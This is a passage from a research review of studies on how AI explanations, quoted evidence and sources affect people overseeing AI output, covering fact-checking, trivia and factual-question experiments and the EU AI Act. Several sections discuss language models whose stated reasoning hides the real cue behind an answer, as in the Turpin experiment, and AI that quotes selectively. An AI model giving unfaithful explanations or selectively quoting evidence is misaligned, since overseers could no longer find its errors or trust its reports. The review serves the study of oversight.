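| Written explanation | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the week in question | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

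Accuracy did not differ significantly. Confidence was significantly higher with the right explanation than with none (p = 0.002). According to the abstract, this rise comes from the presence of text, not its content, but the data don't settle that. The increase with the wrong week's explanation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and in the statistical model it was about 60% as large as the increase with the right one. The difference between the right and wrong explanations was not significant (p = 0.12), but this doesn't show that their effects were equal.

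The other experiments provide little evidence that text always raises confidence. In one experiment with the same task, average confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.81 when the language models received the SHAP values and accuracy statistics. Adding a written explanation raised it to 3.92, but this further increase was not significant. In another experiment, confidence was already about 4 out of 5 without an explanation and hardly changed.

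One experiment resembled a test of learning. The language models saw five worked examples, with or without written explanations, and then judged a new week without an explanation. They were right 40.5% of the time after examples with explanations and 36.4% after examples without. The difference was not significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit. Confidence was the same in both conditions, so any effect the explanations had on confidence did not carry over to a case without them.

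In the last experiment, written explanations made language models worse at spotting forecasts based on corrupted inputs. Lukassen and colleagues corrupted some of the inputs by making past electricity use look too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones, then asked the models whether each forecast was reliable. The models caught 30% of the corrupted cases without written explanations and 15% with them. On normal weeks, the share of forecasts they wrongly called unreliable also fell, from 5% to about 2%. The explanations thus made the models more likely to call any forecast reliable, whether or not its inputs were sound.

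This experiment had no placebo. The explanations described the corrupted inputs as if they made sense, so their content may have been reassuring, but any fluent text might have had the same effect. Borrowing explanations from other weeks, as in the earlier experiment, would have helped separate the effect of the content from the effect of fluent text.

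## Studies of people checking AI output

An overseer reads an AI's output to decide whether to let it through. She may also get better at the task, but her aim is to find the cases in which the AI is wrong, or right for a reason that will fail next time. If she accepts nine right answers and one wrong one, she has failed at that aim, although a learner who did the same would still have had a good lesson.

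Developers also train models on people's judgements of AI output. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that these judgements may become unreliable as models surpass the people who supervise them. Researchers use the term "amplified oversight" for attempts to extend human judgement with help from AI.

Suppose an AI claims that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. It could show a quotation giving the populations of Brazil and South America and leave the reader to do the division, much as a highlight leaves readers to find the reason themselves. Or it could argue for its answer, which is closer to giving a reason.

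Quotations are only loosely comparable to highlights. Unlike a highlighted word, a quotation usually comes from outside the input, and the model may not have relied on it. A quotation also tells the reader something about the world. Even if quotations work better than arguments, it doesn't follow that highlights work better than reasons.

### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested both kinds of help on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users. Online workers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of more careful human raters. The AI assistant for this task works in five steps:

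1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence on each claim.
3. It selects quotations from the pages it finds.
4. It reasons about each claim from the quotations.
5. It rates each claim and then the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs with a faulty format. They used the most common rating as the assistant's verdict and the share of runs that gave that rating as its confidence.

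The assistant was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and individual workers about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of the workers was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the workers' votes for these sentences and the assistant's verdicts for the other 1,638, of which about 92.4% were right. Overall accuracy came to:

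(1,638 × 0.924 + 280 × 0.713) / 1,918 ≈ 89.3%

This is slightly better than the AI alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

They then gave workers different parts of the assistant's output to see which helped on the 280 uncertain sentences. One group had no help and nine had some form of it, with about 72 people in each group. The table compares the groups with unassisted workers:

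| What workers saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better | No significant change |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict | Better | No significant change |
| Verdict only | Better | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict, with or without confidence | Better | Worse |
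| Two opposing arguments, each with its own verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

Workers who saw the reasoning and the verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the verdict was right, the highest scores of any group. When the verdict was wrong, they did worse than workers with no help. Workers who saw only search results and quotations scored 79.3% when the AI was right and 64.0% when it was wrong, compared with 71.3% and 61.5% for workers with no help. Showing only search results and quotations was the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy over all 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023).

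Jain and colleagues conclude that evidence alone led to more appropriate trust than displays that included the AI's explanation, label and confidence. They call it the only form of help that was useful when the AI was right and harmless when it was wrong. But the verdict alone and the reasoning without a verdict also helped significantly when the AI was right. Workers in those two groups did somewhat worse than unassisted workers when the AI was wrong, but not significantly so. The harm was clear only when a verdict came with something to support it, so the study doesn't show that reasoning harms people by itself. Gajos and Mamykina's food experiments also suggest that the recommendation is the problem, since people learned from reasons only when the AI did not recommend an answer.

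"Trust" also has an unusual meaning here, because workers who saw only quotations never learned the AI's verdict and so couldn't accept or reject it. They may have done better on the cases the AI got wrong simply because nobody told them the wrong answer.

The evidence for the overall gain of four points is also weaker than it looks. If none of the nine forms of help had any effect, and the nine tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value of 0.023 or lower. The paper's scores for unassisted workers when the AI was right and when it was wrong would also average about 67%, not 69.3%, unless workers rated some sentences much more often than others.

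A larger group later rated the 280 sentences with quoted evidence, and its majority vote was right on 84.5% of them. Using these votes raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, significantly higher than the 89.3% with unassisted workers. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the gain, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

In the last round, unassisted workers scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first. Quoted evidence no longer helped workers on the uncertain sentences (p = 0.647), and the full display with verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. Either the workers had learned the task or the better ones had stayed on. If they had become good at finding evidence themselves, the assistant's quotations would have added little. The study did not track how much people improved with each form of help, so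 it can't show the source of any learning.

The benefit of combining people with AI may also be specific to this task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested the approach in several areas and found a gain of only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong in 8.9% of cases, so even a perfect way of choosing between them could have added no more than 8.9 points.

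### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually give an answer and explain it, and some add links to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of the explanation and the links. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each, including the one about Brazil, and showed them answers from a fictional AI called Theta, with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers had prepared the answers in 2024 by asking GPT-4o to explain why the right answer was correct, or why the wrong one was. They used each kind half of the time.

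| Shown with Theta's answer | People correct when Theta was right | People correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The explanation made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. More than two thirds of people with sources still accepted the wrong answers, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

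As with the written reasons about moles, the better display depends on how often the AI is right. If people responded the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, sources alone would be better when it was right less than about 57% of the time, and sources with an explanation would be better above that. Most current systems would be well above 57% on questions like these. But high average accuracy doesn't much help an overseer whose job is to find the errors, and when the AI was wrong, the explanation cancelled most of the benefit of the sources.

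The links also affected people who didn't open them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, but sources made people more confident and made them rate Theta's justification more highly. Some participants said that the presence of links made an answer more credible. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so those who clicked may have been more careful and done better anyway. All the links led to real pages that were mostly accurate. The experiment had no placebo, such as links to irrelevant pages, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the pages' content.

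Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, the one for the wrong answer about Brazil put the country's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which disproved the answer by making Brazil's share about half. People were right 30.3% of the time after reading these three explanations, compared with 16.7% after the nine consistent ones (p = 0.002), but about 70% still accepted the wrong answer. The contradictions arose by chance, so those three questions may just have been easier.

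### Quotations as a surface sign

A quotation helps an overseer only if it is relevant to the question, but people may respond to its appearance whether or not it is relevant. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded 24 matches of a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. The systems used models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. On some questions, a team first agreed on an answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The team could then change its answer.

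The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Overreliance was rare. Teams gave up a right answer for a wrong one from the AI in only 1.7% of the cases where they could have. They more often failed to adopt a right answer from the AI when their own was wrong (3.9%). These players knew the game well, had something to win and could discuss their answers, unlike the online workers in most studies.

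Gor and colleagues measured 57 properties of the AI explanations and tested how well each one predicted whether the AI was right and whether the team would choose its answer. The best predictors of a right answer were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% of predictions correct) and whether its reasoning was coherent (72%), both as scored by a language model. The teams' choices tracked simpler properties, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70%) and how similar its wording was to the question (66%).

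So players favoured explanations that looked well supported, though coherence better predicted whether the answer was right. These are correlations, and the AI systems differed in many ways, so we don't know whether adding quotations to an explanation would have made players more likely to choose it. The quotations were still of some use, since how well an explanation was grounded in evidence was among the best predictors of both a right answer and the players' choice. On one question, a player said, "I trust [System 1's] citation more," and the team switched to the right answer.

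When players and AI disagreed, following the more confident answer did about as well as guessing. The AI systems came from different developers, and a confidence score of 90% from one could mean something quite different from 90% from another.

### Who opens the evidence

People do read evidence when it is easy to reach, although most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment ignored the links. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online workers eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a verdict by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a medium-sized language model from 2024. Participants also saw how certain the model was and could open either of the two documents it had used with one click. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

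Each participant also saw one of three texts. The first gave reasons for the verdict, drawn from the documents. The second listed the passages that had raised or lowered the model's certainty, which is nearly a highlight in written form. The third only restated the verdict and the certainty, much like an empty reason. Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, with no significant difference among the three groups.

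Of all participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The arguments reduced this checking. Among people who saw only the restatement, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw explanations.

Warren and colleagues plausibly suggest that the documents kept the explanations from causing overreliance, but every participant could open the documents, so the experiment can't show whether overreliance would have been higher without them. Choosing "more research" was also an easy way to avoid mistakes, because a participant who chose it every time would have shown no overreliance, despite finding no errors.

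The study also found that self-reported trust in the AI was lower among people who said they had used the evidence more often (r = −0.29) and higher among those who said they had used the explanations more often (r = 0.26). Sun (2026), whose doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes the experiment, describes this as a link with "self-reported reliance", although the questionnaire asked about trust. Both correlations are small, and causation could run in either direction. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed," which suggests that distrust led to the use of evidence at least as much as the reverse.

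The documents did not name their sources, so participants looked for other signs of quality. Some found a document more credible because it contained statistics. An AI that quotes selectively could mislead readers who judge this way, and they would have to know the subject to notice what was missing.

### Faithfulness, and reasons that hide a bad cue

An answer can pass a fact-check even if the method that produced it will soon fail. To catch such a method, an overseer needs explanations with high faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model did. Sun distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people.

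Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine of them treated its supporting details as a more or less faithful account of how it had found the answer. Three participants who knew a lot about language models strongly rejected this idea. Kim and colleagues agree with these three, and define such text as an argument for the answer that may not describe how ChatGPT found it.

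The newsgroup classifier discussed earlier relied on the word "Posting" to identify messages by atheists. A highlight on "Posting" would alarm an overseer. If a language model wrote the explanation instead, it might mention that the writer doubts the existence of God. This could be true of the message, and the overseer would approve the prediction without learning that the classifier had ignored those doubts. A fluent explanation hides a bad cue by replacing it with evidence that would normally support the answer. An odd highlight lets the overseer notice that the cue doesn't support the answer, but she can miss this if she invents her own reason for the highlight.

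Turpin and colleagues (2023), whom Sun cites, demonstrated such concealment in language models. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which they had rearranged the options so that the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step reasons for it that did not mention the pattern. Someone checking those reasons for mistakes would have found no sign of the actual cause. The experiment had no highlights, so it does not show whether a highlight would have exposed the pattern. Those models are now old, but recent work that Sun reviews suggests that models still leave some of the computation behind their answers out of their stated reasoning.

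Highlights can be unfaithful too. In one of Sun's studies, several common attribution methods did little to show whether a language model had drawn its answer from the documents it was given or from its training. But highlights are easier to test than stated reasoning, because researchers can remove the marked words and see whether the answer changes. To test stated reasoning, they have to alter a step or make the model forget a fact that the step relies on, and different tests give different results. Sun and colleagues trained three language models to score better on one measure of faithfulness at a time. The gains often did not carry over to other measures, so a good score on one measure is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

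### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers both oversight and explanation. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Under the article, they should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

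Under Article 86, people can ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation if it relies on a high-risk AI system to make certain decisions with serious consequences for them, such as refusing them credit. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

Neither article specifies a choice between highlights and reasons. A highlight alone would probably not give a refused applicant a meaningful explanation, but a fluent letter could misstate the AI's role, as some letters did in the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues.

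Jain and colleagues cite Article 14 when they say that effective oversight requires human-AI complementarity, meaning that people and AI together outperform either alone. This goes further than the law, which requires that people be able to understand and overrule a system but not that the two together be more accurate.

The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, so people may get little from it until the rules that define those systems apply.

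### Proposals for better oversight

A common proposal is for overseers to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, as evidence that this can reduce overreliance. The dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues found almost no difference in final accuracy between judging first and seeing the AI's judgement first. The teams in Gor and colleagues' trivia study rarely gave up a right answer, but they all answered before seeing the AI's answer, so there is no comparison to show whether the order helped.

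A first judgement can also make people stubborn. When a trivia team's answer was wrong, and one of its two AI teammates agreed with it while the other gave the right answer, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. The evidence that making a first judgement prevents errors is mixed, but recording it may still be useful to an overseer, because the record shows how often the AI changes people's minds and in which direction.

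A second proposal is to show the evidence before the argument. Jain and colleagues' results are the best support for it, but they tested evidence without an argument. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above explanations but did not test this. None of these studies compared an argument shown after the evidence with one shown beside it. The results do support leaving out the AI's verdict, at least for people who are new to the task and when the AI is unsure. If an assistant is right far more often than its users, giving its answer would prevent more errors, but the users would no longer be much of a check on it.

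Evidence also has to be easy to reach. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants clicked a link in only about a quarter of the answers that had them, while nearly everyone opened documents in the experiment by Warren and colleagues. The difference in layout may not explain the whole gap, because the tasks also differed, but moving documents into the same window takes little work.

Finally, designers could make reasons easier to check by tying each claim to an exact passage. Jain and colleagues' assistant did part of this, because its quotations were guaranteed to come from the web page. In the trivia tournament, people abandoned wrong answers at a 12% higher rate when explanations pointed to specific clues in the question. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants said they had spotted errors by comparing the explanation with the documents. But these explanations did not significantly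 change how many wrong verdicts participants used, compared with a restatement alone. Checkable reasons can help careful readers find errors, but there is little evidence so far that they lead the average reader to check carefully.

Checking a reason against its sources can show that the answer has support, but not that the model used that support. Testing this requires removing the cited passage, running the model again and seeing whether the answer changes. Overseers can't do this by reading the explanation, so a system for them would have to run the test and display the result beside the reason. None of these studies gave people such a display.
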